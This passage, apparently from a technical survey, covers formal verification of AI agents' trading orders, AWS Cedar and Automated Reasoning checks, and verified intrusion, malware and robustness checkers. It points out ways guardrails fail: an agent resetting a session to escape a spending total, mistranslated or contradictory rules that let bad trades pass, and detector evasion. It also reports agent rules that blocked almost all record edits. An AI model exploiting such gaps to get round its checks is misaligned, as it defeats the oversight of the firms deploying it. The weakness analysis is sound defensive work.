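The difference arises in Rashie's sample order, which is for 50,000 Apple shares "at market". A market order has no stated price and executes at whatever price is available. At $150 a share it would cost $7.5 million, which the rule allows, and at $200 it would cost $10 million. Without a price, Lean can prove neither that the order is within the limit nor that it exceeds it.

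A cautious system should block an order if the claim that it is within limits is either disproved or undecided, but the log should record which. A disproved claim means that the agent tried to exceed a limit, whereas an undecided one may mean only that a price feed was down. A program can separate the two by trying to prove that the order is within limits, then trying to prove that it is not, and reporting "undecided" if both attempts fail.

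Even when the check uses the latest price, an order with a valid proof can exceed the limit if the price rises before the trade executes. At $159 a share, the order is worth $7.95 million and passes, but at $161 it costs the firm $8.05 million. The rule could add a margin, such as 5%, which would raise the assumed price to $166.95 and block the order. It could also require the agent to state a maximum price.

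### Three rules from one sentence

The phrase "available daily capital" is ambiguous about which number to multiply by 10%, and "trades" could mean each trade or all of them together. The table formalises the sentence in three ways for a firm that starts the day with $80 million and only buys. The last column shows the most an agent could spend in ten orders.

| Reading | Limit | Most spent in ten orders |
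|---|---|---|
| Start-of-day capital, each order | Every order ≤ $8 million | $80 million |
| Remaining capital, each order | Every order ≤ 10% of what is left | $52.1 million |
| Start-of-day capital, daily total | All orders together ≤ $8 million | $8 million |

All three readings block the $10 million order and allow a first order of $7 million, so a compliance officer who tested the translation on those two orders would not notice any difference. A series of $7 million orders reveals it. The daily-total reading blocks the second order. The remaining-capital reading allows the second but blocks the third, because by then its limit has fallen to $6.6 million. The start-of-day reading allows the first eleven, which total $77 million.

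It is also unclear whether "available" includes money the firm could borrow, and whether it excludes money reserved for orders that have not yet executed. Lean can check proofs about any of these versions, so the version used depends on the formal rule, which Aristotle writes under the protocol.

More precise wording of the rules helps even without a prover. *PolicyGuard* (2026) studied the review of contracts against company policies, with a language model making the final decision. Adding a more precise version of each rule to the original wording raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%.

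### The US market access rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Rashie presents it as a response to disasters including the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, but the SEC adopted the rule in November 2010.

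The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires separate limits on single orders and on their total. Brokers must have controls to block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate", for each customer and for the broker itself. They must also block duplicate orders and erroneous ones, checking for errors either by the price and size of each order or by looking at orders over a short period. The formula shares × price ≤ capital / 10 helps block erroneous orders, but it does not enforce an aggregate threshold, because an agent can split a large purchase into many small orders. To enforce that threshold, the statement to prove must include the amount already committed, and another part of the system must keep that total correctly.

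Rashie argues that a filter based on a language model would breach the rule's requirement of "direct and exclusive control", because it might let some bad orders through. In the regulation, that phrase means that the broker must be the one who controls the safeguards. The safeguards must be "reasonably designed", which doesn't require a proof or clearly rule out a statistical filter. If an outside company's model writes the formal rules, the broker may have to show that it still controls those rules.

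A proof also leaves out much of the rule. The broker has to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive has to certify them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of a 2026 report by the brokers' self-regulatory body, lists common failings among firms. Some set thresholds that were unreasonable for their business or could not document why they had chosen them. Others had no adequate procedure for changing limits during the day, or relied on several separate controls without considering them together. Proving that an order is below $8 million does not show whether $8 million is a sensible limit or who was allowed to change it.

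### Cedar: proofs about the checker

Amazon's engineers proved theorems about the method Cedar runs on every request, rather than about each request separately. Cedar's rules are either "permit" or "forbid", and it allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. One theorem in Lean states that Cedar denies any request to which a forbid rule applies, whatever the other rules are.

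According to AWS, the Lean model has 1,673 lines, the proofs 5,714 and the production code, written in Rust, 24,915. The theorems are about the Lean model. The evidence that the Rust code behaves the same way comes from the millions of random tests, which could miss a rare difference.

For a rule as simple as a spending limit, this approach gives nearly everything a proof for each order would, and it is much easier to run. The trading limit would become a rule forbidding any order worth more than $8 million.

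In March 2026 AWS made Cedar rules for agents generally available (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The service blocks every tool call that no rule permits. Users can write rules in English, and a language model translates them into Cedar. A first check then confirms that each rule refers to tools and inputs that exist. A second, called Cedar Analysis, turns the rules into formulas and looks for logical faults. AWS gives the example of a refund rule that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", where the author meant "or". Cedar Analysis can prove that such a rule never permits anything. It can also compare two versions of a rule set and report that the new one is more permissive, so it would catch a later change of the trading limit from $8 million to $80 million. If the first translation already had $80 million, however, there would be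 no logical fault for the analysis to flag.

Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so it cannot add up a day's orders. Around the end of July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension whose rules can refer to earlier actions. An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* forbids any transfer that would bring the five-minute total to 3,000 or more, so an agent that tries to send 1,000 three times in that period succeeds only twice.

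Such a rule is easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a cap of $5,000 and three transfers of $2,000 that arrive at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero at each check and the rule allows all three. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requested transfers, blocks the third.

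Dogwood's totals also cover only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so an agent that can start a new session can start a new total. Its time windows run backwards from the present. A daily limit would need windows tied to the clock, which AWS lists as a planned feature.

A more serious limitation is that Cedar Analysis does not work on rules about past actions. InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. Amazon's tools therefore cannot yet analyse aggregate limits like those in the market access rule. A firm could keep the running total in its own ledger and pass it to Cedar as an ordinary number. Cedar Analysis could then check the rule, but the rule would enforce the limit correctly only if the ledger were accurate.

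### Automated Reasoning checks: measuring the translation

Amazon has published much more evidence about a related service for text, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's policy documents, for example on refunds or loan terms. AWS announced its release in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), promising "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, November 2025) describes the system, and a later version by An, Bayless and colleagues reports tests of the public service.

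Language models first translate the policy document into logical rules, which experts can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into facts P and a conclusion C. An SMT solver then compares these with the rules M. It gives one of three main verdicts:

- Valid: M and P together imply C.
- Invalid: M and P together imply that C is false.
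- Satisfiable: C is consistent with M and P but does not follow from them.

Other verdicts cover facts that contradict the rules, text that the models cannot translate, text that is too complex, and translations that disagree. By default, all three translations must agree.

An and colleagues illustrate "Satisfiable" with a park's admission fees. A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers no, overlooking the option to pay part of the fee with credits. Without credits, the $37.50 low-season fee comes to $35.75 after the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax. Credits cost 60 cents per dollar of the fee, but using them reduces the discount to 25%, which raises the fee before tax to $38.125. Paying $15 of that with credits costs $9 and leaves $23.125 to pay in cash, so the total with tax is $35.34 and the senior can visit. Two Claude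 models from 2025 judged the chatbot's answer valid, while ARc's solver found the exception.

To test the service, An and colleagues used questions about 59 documents with human-labelled answers. They made some answers wrong, for instance by removing a necessary condition. This gave 563 cases, 377 of them valid. Each system judged every case three times, making 1,689 decisions. Nobody corrected the automatically translated policies beforehand.

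| Method | Wrong approvals | Valid answers approved | "Soundness" | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 10 | 14.9% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| ARc, without repeated translation | 27 | 28.0% | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 30 | 32.4% | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| LINC, an earlier logic-based method | 1 | 6.6% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT, based on consistency between answers | 118 | 86.3% | 93.0% | 89.2% |

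An and colleagues define "soundness" in this table as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions, which is different from the guarantee that verifiers give. A service that approved nothing would score 100%. ARc made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, so it scored 99.4%. But it approved only 179 answers, so about one approval in 18 was wrong, compared with about one in 13 for the language-model judges. Logic has a modest advantage over the judges in the share of approvals that were wrong, but ARc approved fewer than half as many valid answers as they did.

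ARc withheld approval from 89% of answers, including 548 that should not have been approved and 962 that should have been. An and colleagues accept this because wrongly approving an answer, such as one telling a customer that they qualify for a loan at 0% interest, can do more harm than sending a correct answer to a human. They also let the chatbot revise its answers using the solver's explanations. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers that ARc classified as valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Revision also gives a wrong answer more chances to pass. In a separate test with up to ten revisions, ARc's soundness was 89.9% when measured against verdicts from three language-model judges, which also make mistakes.

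Correcting the rules by hand helped more than any change of method. On an airline's refund policy, it raised the share of valid answers that ARc approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. The corrections took several hours, and the test had only 62 cases. With the corrected rules, ARc approved 20 answers, all correctly, but a system whose approvals were wrong one time in ten would also get all 20 right about 12% of the time.

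According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service reports findings but does not block anything, so a company using it needs its own software to act on them. A "valid" result covers only what the rules have variables for. If a policy accepts late homework with a doctor's note but has no variable for forged notes, the claim "I can submit late because I have a fake doctor's note" may pass. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is too slow for most automated trading.

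### Correct proofs from wrong rules

If Aristotle wrote "capital" where the rule should have "capital / 10", Lean would accept a proof that the $10 million order complies, because 10 million is less than 80 million. Rashie notes that Lean rejects faulty reasoning, which Aristotle then repairs, but also states that the result is correct only "relative to the formalized problem statement". Lean would not reject the wrong limit, because it is not an error in reasoning.

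Contradictory rules can do more damage than a single wrong limit. Suppose one rule refuses every order above $8 million and another approves every order that reduces an existing risk. A $9 million order that reduces a risk is both refused and approved. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Rashie describes storing the firm's limits as axioms, which Lean accepts without checking that they are consistent. With these two rules as axioms, Lean could prove that any order complies, including the $10 million purchase. Defining a compliant order as one that meets every condition on a list would be safer, because conflicting conditions would then block orders rather than let them through.

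Real documents contain conflicts of this kind. The airline policy that An and colleagues tested denies a refund to anyone who did not take a flight that operated, but a later passage grants one to passengers the airline refused to board. The automatic translation recorded both as rules without exceptions. ARc tests for contradictions before it approves an answer, so it flagged the conflict and listed the two rules.

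Rashie identifies translation as the protocol's main weakness, because someone who can influence it may get the system to accept a rule that permits what the firm wanted to forbid. The paper recommends using a fixed table that ties each financial term to one Lean symbol and keeping outside text away from the translator. It also proposes running the system in a sandbox, which restricts what code can reach on the host computer, to contain the damage from a malicious proof. A sandbox can protect the computer, but it would not stop a bad trade that has a proof, because the system is designed to release such trades.

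An automatic translation can also be too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records into Cedar. They checked the translation for errors in syntax and logic, and used a language model to judge whether it matched the original meaning. Earlier researchers had hand-coded 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of an agent with those hand-coded safeguards attempting ordinary tasks, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record.

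Mondl and colleagues present the high rate of blocking as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy. The test did not measure whether the agent could still do its job, so the high rate could equally mean that the rules make the agent nearly useless for anything but reading. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before each change. Mondl and colleagues acknowledge the danger of making rules too strict, which they say leads developers to switch the protection off altogether.

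## Detectors of network attacks and malware: rules for traffic, and robustness near known samples

Language models are too large for neural network verifiers, but many of the networks that researchers train to detect attacks are small enough. Unlike dosing and credit networks, these detectors get some of their inputs from people who want them to be wrong. An attacker can keep varying an attack until the detector misses it, so a good score on past attacks is weak evidence that the detector will catch the next one. A proof that covers a whole region of inputs is stronger evidence, if the attacker cannot easily leave that region.

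A network intrusion detection system watches traffic and raises an alarm when a connection looks like an attack. Traditional systems match traffic against signatures, which are hand-written descriptions of known attacks. Researchers hope that learned models will also catch new attacks, but Flood (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, notes that few organisations use them because they doubt the models' reliability.

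*Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (Flood, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) cites an investigation in which detectors had almost perfect F1 scores on the dataset that supplied their training data, but scored below 0.5 on another. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that the detector catches, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. To improve performance on other datasets, Flood and colleagues write rules about traffic, train a neural network to obey them and prove that it does.

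### Why a small distance fits traffic badly

Their detector classifies flows, which are the series of packets that make up each connection. For each of the first ten packets, the network receives the size, the direction, the time since the previous packet and the TCP flags, which are markers that open, acknowledge or close a connection. For the whole flow, it also receives the transport protocol and TimeElapsed, the time since the last flow between the same two addresses. Each of the 42 inputs is on a scale from 0 to 1.

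The usual specification would be local robustness around known samples. Suppose each input may change by up to 0.1. Two attackers overload the same website with requests, but one has a slower link, so a timing input is 0.2 in one flow and 0.6 in the other. A proof around the first flow does not cover the second, although both have the same purpose. The region around the first flow also includes points that no traffic could produce, such as a packet whose direction is a tenth of the way from "in" to "out".

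Flood and colleagues therefore wrote global properties, which do not depend on having a similar flow in the data.

### Related, bounded and unknown features

To write such a rule, an expert first sorts the features by what is known about them:

- A related feature bears directly on whether a flow is an attack. The rule names an interval [α, β] and requires a fixed answer for every flow whose value lies in it.
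- A bounded feature should not matter within a stated interval. If two flows differ only in that feature and both values lie in the interval, the network must give them the same answer.
- An unknown feature has no rule, and the network learns its significance from the data.

In an attack that overloads a web server with requests, the same page receives many requests in quick succession, so TimeElapsed is a related feature. The size of the request packet varies for harmless reasons, so it is a bounded feature. It should stay in the inputs because a very large request could be hiding something. The meaning of the flags may be unclear, in which case they are unknown features. The expert would sort the features differently for another kind of attack.

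The first test was nmap, a tool that finds out which services on a computer accept connections. An ordinary nmap scan consists of quick, short handshakes with nearly fixed packet sizes. The rule for it is that, for every flow x,

if TimeElapsed(x) ≤ β and αᵢ ≤ sizeᵢ(x) ≤ βᵢ for packets i = 1, 2 and 3, then N(x) = malicious,

where N is the network. The rule limits four inputs and leaves the other 38 free, so a proof covers every value those 38 can take.

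### The loop from rule to proof

The rules are written in Vehicle, the language that linked Marabou to Rocq in the antibiotic proof, and they have two uses. The first is adversarial training, which means training on inputs chosen because the current model gets them wrong. A search program starts from a flow that meets a rule's conditions and repeatedly shifts its features in the direction that most increases the network's error, moving the flow back whenever it leaves the region the rule describes. The resulting flows join the training data with the label the rule prescribes. They also fill gaps in the data, for instance by supplying values of TimeElapsed that no recorded attack had.

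After training, Marabou searches for a flow that breaks the rule. If it proves that none exists, the work on that rule is finished. If it returns a counterexample, a person has to decide whether that flow could really occur. If so, the network is at fault and needs more training; otherwise, the rule is at fault.

In an example from Flood and colleagues, a rule about harmless traffic does not limit a flow's duration, so Marabou may report that the network classifies a flow with a negative duration as malicious. No such flow exists, so the expert adds a condition that excludes it and runs the check again. Other counterexamples had impossible packet sizes or flag combinations. Some rules needed more than 40 counterexamples and revisions before Marabou could prove them.

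Each of these revisions shrinks the region the proof covers. If an expert wrongly judges a strange flow to be impossible, the specification will exclude a real counterexample, and the finished proof will not reveal the mistake.

Before adversarial training, Marabou could not prove any of the nmap properties, even after the team reduced the regions they covered. After adversarial training, the network satisfied the properties and scored a perfect 1.0 on test scans. The score is unremarkable because nmap scans are so alike. The earlier failure is more informative, because ordinary training on even a simple, repetitive attack had produced a network that broke basic rules about it.

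The number of checks also limits what a rule can cover. Each of the ten packets can travel in either direction, so a rule that must hold for every pattern of directions needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 checks. In the next experiment, Flood and colleagues kept only four common patterns, which reduced the checks to 16. Those patterns covered about 60% of the malicious training data, and the guarantee does not apply to the rest.

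### Results on other datasets and other attacks

The main experiment concerned denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server so it cannot answer its real users. The rules combine a standard TCP handshake, a standard opening web request, plausible packet sizes and plausible gaps between packets.

| Condition on the flow | Required answer |
|---|---|
| The handshake or the opening web request departs from the standard form | Malicious |
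| Standard in every respect, and no recent flow between the same addresses | Benign |
| Standard in every respect, but soon after another flow between the same addresses | Malicious |
| Soon after another flow, with abnormal gaps between packets | Malicious |

The paper and Flood's thesis both print "benign" as the answer for rapid but otherwise standard traffic. The surrounding text treats such traffic as an attack, so "benign" is probably a misprint.

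The network had hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, and checking all the rules took about eight minutes. Its recorded training data came from CIC IDS 2017, a public collection of artificially generated traffic. One test used the 2018 edition of the collection. The other used attacks the team generated with a tool named DetGen, varying the attacker's bandwidth, page size and packet padding. LUCID, in the table below, is a specialised denial-of-service detector whose design Marabou cannot handle. All figures are F1 scores.

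| Test | Same network, ordinary training | LUCID | Network trained on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, CIC IDS 2018 | 0.558 | 0.542 | 0.911 |
| Denial of service, DetGen | 0.562 | 0.547 | 0.952 |
| SSH password guessing, CIC IDS 2018 | 0.446 | not reported | 0.887 |
| SSH password guessing, DetGen | not reported | not reported | 0.806 |
| FTP password guessing, DetGen | 0.491 | not reported | 0.894 |

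The tests split traffic evenly between attacks and harmless flows. A detector that flagged everything would score about 0.67 on them, so the networks without the rules had learned almost nothing that carried over to new data.

The paper reports a 40% improvement in generalisation, and the abstract of Flood's thesis reports over 35%. Both figures are absolute differences taken from the same set of denial-of-service scores. The smallest gain is 0.353 (from 0.558 to 0.911), over the same network with ordinary training, and the largest is 0.405 (from 0.547 to 0.952), over LUCID. Relative to the starting scores, these gains are 63% and 74%.

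The improvement comes from the training data that the rules generated, and the proof adds a guarantee. A larger detector trained on the same generated flows might do as well or better, but the comparison with LUCID does not test this. With the new training, accuracy on the training data fell from above 0.99 to between 0.88 and 0.96. Flood attributes the drop to the earlier network having memorised its dataset.

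The network trained only on denial-of-service traffic, yet Marabou proved that it also satisfies rules about password-guessing attacks on SSH and FTP logins, two ways of connecting to a remote computer. Denial-of-service and password-guessing attacks both open many connections in quick succession, a pattern the network had learned to recognise from the denial-of-service rules. The login rules are narrow, however, because they fix the exact size of each of the ten packets.

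For comparison, the team trained a network for local robustness, the usual approach, using a distance of 0.1, and confirmed with Vehicle that it was robust around each input point. Its F1 score on new data was 0.579, hardly better than with ordinary training. They also tried BARS, a statistical method that estimates a safe distance around a sample by adding random noise to it. For the network trained on the rules, BARS gave safe distances greater than 1, more than the full range of a feature. Most of the noise had pushed features below 0, where no real traffic lies, so the distances were not very informative.

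Proofs can also show what the network relies on. Flood and colleagues raised the limit on TimeElapsed in the attack rules until Marabou could no longer prove them. When they added abnormal gaps between packets as a condition, Marabou could prove the rules up to a much higher limit, so the network treated those gaps as a sign of an attack.

### How much traffic the proved rules cover

Specifications are usually accepted without checking, but Flood and colleagues counted how many recorded flows theirs described. The complete set of denial-of-service attack rules matched 99.9% of the attacks in the training data and all of those in the test data. The rules that Marabou had proved matched 65.6% of the training attacks and 82.8% of the test attacks. For SSH attacks, the proved rules matched 40.9% and 57.4%. So no proof covers about one in six of the denial-of-service attack flows in the test data,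 and the only evidence that the detector will catch them is its F1 score.

The rules for harmless traffic matched only 7.1% of harmless flows in the denial-of-service training data and 2.2% in the test data, so the proofs give almost no assurance against false alarms. Flood and colleagues explain that these rules deliberately describe a small part of normal traffic. The match rate may also be low because the rule for harmless web traffic requires every packet to have at least 40 bytes, and the software fills in zeros when a flow has fewer than ten packets, so short connections don't match.

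The published counts leave out harmless flows that match an attack rule, and counting those flows would show whether the rules are too broad. As printed, the rule for malformed connections looks much too broad for a general network, because it requires the detector to label as malicious every flow that does not begin with a standard TCP handshake and a web request. Looking up a website's address usually involves neither, so a detector that followed the rule exactly would flag almost every lookup. The rule makes more sense for a sensor that sees only the traffic to a web server.

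All the test traffic was also artificial. Flood's thesis argues that the standard datasets are repetitive and simpler than the benchmarks in other fields, and that their flaws can distort results badly. The gains are good evidence that the rules help when the dataset changes, but it is still unknown how the detector would perform on a working network.

### Counterexamples as a diagnosis

In another experiment, Flood and colleagues used Marabou to look for weaknesses in a separate detector, trained without adversarial training to recognise SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a website's input. The detector's F1 score was 0.81. They used Marabou to check whether the detector would still flag a given attack flow if some of the flow's features changed by up to a set amount, and then raised that amount in steps.

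The study allowed only changes an attacker could plausibly make. Only the attacker's own packets could change, and features could only increase. The detector withstood small changes but began to miss attacks when the permitted change exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing one kind of feature alone often reversed the detector's answer. A second kind had to change far more to have the same effect, and changing a third alone never did. The weak points also varied from flow to flow. Developers can use these results to decide which inputs need better training data, which is harder to learn from an overall score.

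The search took about 12 hours per flow on a laptop, and its findings hold only for that one network. It also relied on the assumption that any feature values within the limits correspond to traffic that someone could send. In a later chapter of the thesis, Flood works on this gap by specifying changes to packets instead of features.

### Malware classifiers near known samples

Malware detectors face the same problem with files instead of traffic. *Case Study* (Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) checks their local robustness with two neural network verifiers, NNV and nnenum. The first dataset contains 134,435 files, 43% of them malicious, and describes each file with 2,381 numbers, such as its size and the frequency of each byte value. The networks were tiny, with either no hidden layer or a single hidden layer of 4 or 16 units, and were about 99% accurate.

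The verifiers then tried to prove, for 100 files, that the answer would stay the same if each feature changed by a small percentage of its range. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three networks and two tools.

| Features allowed to change | How many | Largest change | Files certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,381 | 0.01% | 94% to 100% |
| All | 2,381 | 0.1% | 19% to 34% |
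| Continuous and discrete | 39 | 0.1% | 96% to 100% |
| Discrete only | 34 | 1% | 68% to 92% |
| Continuous only | 5 | 10% | 56% to 82% |

At a change of 0.1%, the certified share depends almost entirely on which features are allowed to change. Robinette and colleagues argue that some changes are not meaningful, because many of the 2,381 features are codes or yes-or-no answers, and a yes-or-no answer cannot change by 0.1%. They therefore consider continuous and discrete features the most suitable for this test. The result for those features looks far better, but it covers only 39 of the 2,381.

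Setting the allowed change as a percentage of each feature's range causes a further difficulty, because the ranges differ widely. Robinette and colleagues give the example of a feature that runs from 3 to 567, for which 0.1% is about 0.56. If the feature is a count, it cannot change by less than 1, so the certificate covers no real change in it. The widest range among the discrete features is about 4.3 billion, for which 0.1% is more than four million.

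The certified shares also combine malicious and harmless files. A certificate around a harmless file means that small changes will not cause a false alarm, which is useful but does not help stop an attacker.

The second dataset consists of programs turned into grey images, with each byte drawn as a pixel. Programs from the same malware family share code, so their images are often similar. Robinette and colleagues trained networks to sort 9,339 of these images into 25 families. When every pixel could change by up to one, two or three of 255 brightness steps, the verifiers certified between 62% and 94% of 125 images. With changes of up to two steps, NNV certified none of the five images from either of two families, for any of the networks. For another family, with only 55 training images, it certified all five for every network. An average over families is therefore a poor guide to how well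 a detector resists changes to a particular kind of malware.

A pixel's brightness represents the value of a byte, but one pixel can stand for many bytes because the images were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Changing most bytes of a working program by one would usually break it. An attacker would be more likely to add material that the program never uses, which can change some pixels completely. The certified region therefore includes many files that would not run and leaves out many working ones.

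*Case Study* used an early version of NNV's approach to malware, and *NNV3* (2026) presents a newer version that handles more kinds of network. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) replaced the verifier with a statistical method to address metamorphic engines, which rewrite a program's code without changing what it does.

The detector uses decision trees and 2,381 features, in groups of about 50. To classify a file, it makes 50 altered copies of the file's features, each with a random 20% of the groups set to zero and random noise added to some of the rest. It classifies each copy and takes the majority result. The size of the majority determines how large a change the certificate covers.

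The certificate is a statistical estimate, not a proof. If all 50 copies agree, the usual 95% confidence calculation shows only that at least 93% of all possible copies would give the same answer. Deleting groups cannot by itself guarantee that the majority answer survives, because a change within one group can affect every copy that kept that group, which is 80% of them. As with the other distance-based certificates, someone still has to measure whether a rewritten program stays within the certified distance.

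### Training until the property is proved

Earlier, in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), Chen, Liao and colleagues first chose rules that must hold for every input, then kept training a classifier until a verifier proved that it obeyed them.

Their example is a detector of cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Its two inputs are whether the page uses WebAssembly, a format for fast code, and how many web workers, or background tasks, the page starts. The classifier is a set of clauses such as "if the page does not use WebAssembly and has at most one worker, add −1.99". It adds up the values from the clauses that apply and flags the page if the total is at least 0.

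The rule is that more workers must never make a page look less suspicious. The verifier found two pages that broke it. Both use WebAssembly, but the page with one worker scored higher than the page with three. The one-worker page's score came from a clause worth R₁ and the other's from a clause worth R₂, so the program added the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂ and retrained the classifier. The verifier then proved that the retrained classifier follows the rule.

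In larger cases the program repeats this many times and keeps every constraint it has added. Flood and colleagues' method adds difficult examples to the training data, which only encourages the network to obey a rule, and then checks whether it does. Chen and colleagues' program returns a classifier only if it satisfies the rules, and it may stop without finding one.

The verifier translates the clauses into true-or-false variables and gives them to the optimiser Gurobi. Chen and colleagues used the verifier for five kinds of property. Some of these refer to low-cost features, which an attacker can change with almost no effort, such as the number of links in a spam account's posts.

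- Monotonicity: the same rule as for credit scores, applied here to features such as the number of web workers.
- Stability: changing one low-cost feature, by any amount, moves the score by at most a set constant.
- High confidence: if the classifier is at least 98% sure that an input is malicious, changing any one low-cost feature does not clear it.
- Redundancy: if the classifier is that sure, changing several low-cost features in the same group does not clear the input either.
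- Small neighbourhood: small changes to all features at once, relative to how much each normally varies, move the score only a little.

Chen and colleagues used prices to decide which features an attacker could change cheaply. They examined 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, against $298 for longer names, and prices also rose with the number of followers. Under a rule that more followers never make an account look more suspicious, a spammer therefore has to pay for more followers to benefit from this feature.

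The spam-account detector that satisfied all five properties caught 81.6% of spam accounts, compared with 87.0% for ordinary boosted trees, and its false-alarm rate was 2.4% rather than 2.3%. A cryptojacking detector with four of the properties still caught every malicious page in the test, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. That increase could matter more than the lost detections in the spam case, because most web pages are harmless. Training the three kinds of detector in the study typically took 25 minutes, 29 hours and three days, compared with about a minute without the properties.

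For a third task, detecting spam links, the high-confidence property let the detector use low-cost features without depending on them entirely. It detected 97.6% of the links, compared with 79.9% for a model of the same size that did not use those features, but the false alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 5.4%.

A proof of one of these properties can be weaker than its name suggests. The stability constant for spam accounts was 8, so a classifier could satisfy the stability rule even if changing one low-cost feature lowered its score by 8. On the usual log-odds scale, that drop could take a score from about 3.9 to −4.1, reducing the classifier's confidence that an account is spam from 98% to less than 2%. The high-confidence rule forbids this, but only when one feature changes at a time. The redundancy rule covers several changes within a group, but neither rule applies to an attacker who changes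 features in two groups.

### When a proof binds the attacker

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, argue that limits on distance from a known sample suit pictures much better than malware. A forged logo must still look right to a person, so the forger can change it only slightly. A malware author needs only to keep the file working, because nobody looks at its bytes.

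They therefore define robustness by a list of transformations available to the attacker. The notation P ≤ P′ means that some series of these transformations turns program P into P′. A detector is robust if, whenever it flags P, it also flags every P′ with P ≤ P′, however many or large the changes.

One way to achieve this is through monotonicity, the property that lenders want for debt and risk. Suppose that no transformation in M can lower any feature, and that the detector's score never falls when a feature rises. Then P′ scores at least as high as P, so the detector flags P′ too. The number of sections in a file can meet the first condition because adding material never reduces it, but the proportion of the file made up of a given byte cannot, because adding other bytes lowers it.

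By this definition, the certificates of Robinette and colleagues hardly bind a malware author, because a working variant can lie far outside the certified distance. Chen and colleagues' rules bind a spammer only through certain features, and partly by making evasion expensive, so their strength depends on prices that can change.

Some features covered by the rules for network traffic are harder for an attacker to change than others. An attacker who relies on rapid requests cannot slow them down much without weakening the attack, so a rule about TimeElapsed is hard to escape. But the same rules also fix the form of the handshake and the pattern of packet directions, which an attacker may have some freedom to change. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) call the work of Flood and colleagues the closest template for certifying systems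 that people try to deceive. They also warn that a certificate can be correct and still cover the wrong set of changes.

Gimenez and colleagues show how much worse a detector can perform when it has the stronger guarantee. They chose 40 features that an attacker without the malware's source code would find difficult to lower, and compared models using these features with models using a standard set of several thousand. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. AUC, the measure from the credit models, here reflects how well a detector ranks malicious files above harmless ones.

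| Features and model | AUC | Files still caught after all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 features, monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% |
| 40 features, monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| 40 features, random forest (not monotone) | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Standard features, boosted trees (not monotone) | 97.5% | 75.0% |

Only the two monotone models with the 40 features have a proof, and they are much worse at telling malware from ordinary software. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest, which lost only 1.5% of the files in the tests but has no guarantee against a new attack. The proof also depends on the list M, and it does not cover the removal of features that the detector counts, which an attacker with the source code can do.

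## Errors in the verifiers and a robustness certifier that was itself proved correct

The proofs about dosing, traffic and malware networks depend on verifiers such as Marabou and NNV. These are large programs written for speed, and an error in one can make a false property look proved. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) studied robustness certifiers, related programs that decide whether a network's answer would stay the same under small changes to the input. They found three ways to make an existing certifier accept answers that were not robust. They then wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. As far as they know, nobody had verified the code of such a certifier before.

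### A certificate from one multiplication

The certifier they examined implements a method that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021. A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the highest, so its answer can change only if another class closes the gap. The method uses a number L, called a Lipschitz bound, that limits how fast the gap can vary. If the input moves by a distance d, the gap changes by at most L·d. The answer therefore survives every change of size ε or less if, for every other class,

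gap > L·ε.

Suppose the gap is 1.5 and ε is 0.3. With L = 4, the certifier calculates that the gap can shrink by at most 1.2, so it accepts the answer. If the correct bound is 6, the gap could shrink by 1.8 and another class could overtake the predicted one. The certificate would then be false, even though the certifier multiplied and compared correctly.

The certifier calculates L from the weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. ReLU never moves two points further apart, so the certifier can multiply the layers' norms together. For the last layer, it instead uses the length of the difference between the two classes' rows of weights.

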